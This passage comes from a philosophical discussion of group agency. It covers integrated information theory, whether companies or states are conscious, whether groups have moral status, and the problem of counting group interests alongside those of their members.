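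List prefers the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, which links consciousness to how much the parts of a system depend on one another. This might explain why damage to some parts of the brain affects consciousness more than damage to others. The cerebellum, for example, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but its parts are less integrated and it apparently produces no consciousness.

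To measure integration, List uses a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. We divide the parts of a system into two sets, A and B. We then randomise B and measure how uncertain A's next state, A′, is for someone who knows A's present state. After doing the same the other way round, we add the results:

E = H(A′ | A) + H(B′ | B)

For a deterministic system whose halves do not affect each other, E is zero. The system's integration is the value of E at the division where E is smallest relative to the number of parts in the smaller set.

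List expects companies and states to have low integration for three reasons. They consist of fairly self-contained units, even a central body such as a board would keep working tolerably well if some of its members acted at random, and most of the information processing happens inside individual people. He concludes that a group would score far below a mouse. Nobody has calculated the score for a real company, which would require a complete diagram of its connections, so his conclusion is an informed guess, and the theory behind it is controversial.

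Tononi's theory also contains an *exclusion postulate*, which says that when one system is nested inside another, only the more integrated one is conscious. People are presumably more integrated than their companies, so the companies would not be conscious. Schwitzgebel finds the postulate hard to believe. He points out that in a large and elaborate enough election, one more mail-in ballot could make the whole electorate more integrated than any voter. All the voters would then lose consciousness while behaving exactly as before.

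None of this depends on whether a group's goal is nonlocal. Suppose a million and one people always adopt the view that most of them currently hold. The majority view depends on all of them and perfectly predicts the group's future views. But however we divide the group in two, each part's next state depends on just one bit, the current majority view. Neither term in E can exceed one bit, so the group's integration can't exceed two bits, however large the group is. Aaronson describes a system that does mechanical arithmetic and has enormous integration but nothing like a goal.

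Carroll and Parola's examples of nonlocal emergence illustrate the same point without any mathematics. They include a mental state and a treaty, and a treaty neither feels anything nor deserves blame. Schwitzgebel's argument also doesn't depend on group goals being irreducible. He thinks the United States could be conscious even if the actions of its people fully explained everything it did.

### Does the group matter for its own sake?

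A company can have rights without mattering for its own sake. List calls a right *derivative* if it exists because it serves something else, as a doctor's professional powers serve patients. Companies need the right to own property and sign contracts to be useful to people. A right is *non-derivative* if it rests on the moral status of whoever holds it.

List considers several criteria for moral status. Membership of the human species would exclude animals. Having goals would include both British Petroleum and self-driving cars. Moral agency would include some companies but exclude great apes. He takes experience, or the potential for it, to be a necessary condition. He thinks groups have next to none, so although they can bear responsibility, they have only derivative rights. He applies this to the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which extended certain free-speech rights to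 corporations, and concludes that corporations should have those rights only if they serve people's interests. *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations*, which appeared online in 2015, goes further, arguing that only individual humans can have rights or duties, even if the best social science treats organisations as persons.

Someone who bases moral status on goals alone must accept that our three-firm network matters for its own sake, and that an ant colony does too, in addition to its ants. Basing moral status on moral agency would exclude both. Basing it on interests would not settle the question, because people disagree about what an interest is. If anything with a goal has an interest in achieving it, the network has interests. But if having an interest requires that setbacks feel bad, or at least can feel bad, moral status again depends on experience.

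Moral status may also not be all or nothing. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, note that organisations have no right to vote or to life, but that we can owe it to them to keep our promises or show gratitude. In their view, neither the members' features nor the organisation's can explain this alone. It would be hard to owe the three-firm network even this much, because nobody could accept a promise on its behalf.

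### Counting the same people twice

If groups' interests matter for their own sake, we have to decide how to add them to their members' interests. Suppose a country's goal is simply to maximise the sum of its citizens' welfare. A dam would benefit each of its 100 citizens by one unit and harm each of 150 people downstream, who belong to no organised group, by one unit. If we count only people, the dam does 50 units more harm than good. If we add the country's own interest, worth another 100 units, it does 50 units more good than harm. But the country's interest consists of its citizens' interests, so we have counted those twice and the interests of the people downstream only once.

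When no member shares the group's goal, giving that goal weight doesn't count anyone twice, but the result can be worse. The couple who decided separately how much to spend on their children behaved like one agent with a goal that nobody in the household had. If they have 100 to spend and we weigh both partners' preferences equally (leaving the children's own interests aside), the best division gives each partner 25 and the children 50. If we add the household's goal as a third interest with the same weight, the best division gives each partner about 28.6 and the children 42.9. Both partners prefer the first division, so adding the household's goal would make them both worse off.

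It is also unclear how many groups to count. One woman may belong to a household, a firm and a country, and two analysts may find different goals in the same firm. If every real group goal carried moral weight, she could gain more influence over what we ought to do by founding companies.

People who base moral status on experience avoid these problems as long as groups feel nothing. But Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. If it is, they face these problems too. Its experiences would exist in addition to those of its citizens, so counting them wouldn't be double counting, and leaving them out would ignore someone. We would then need to know what makes the country's experiences better or worse, and Schwitzgebel doesn't claim to know what, if anything, the United States feels when it enforces an embargo.
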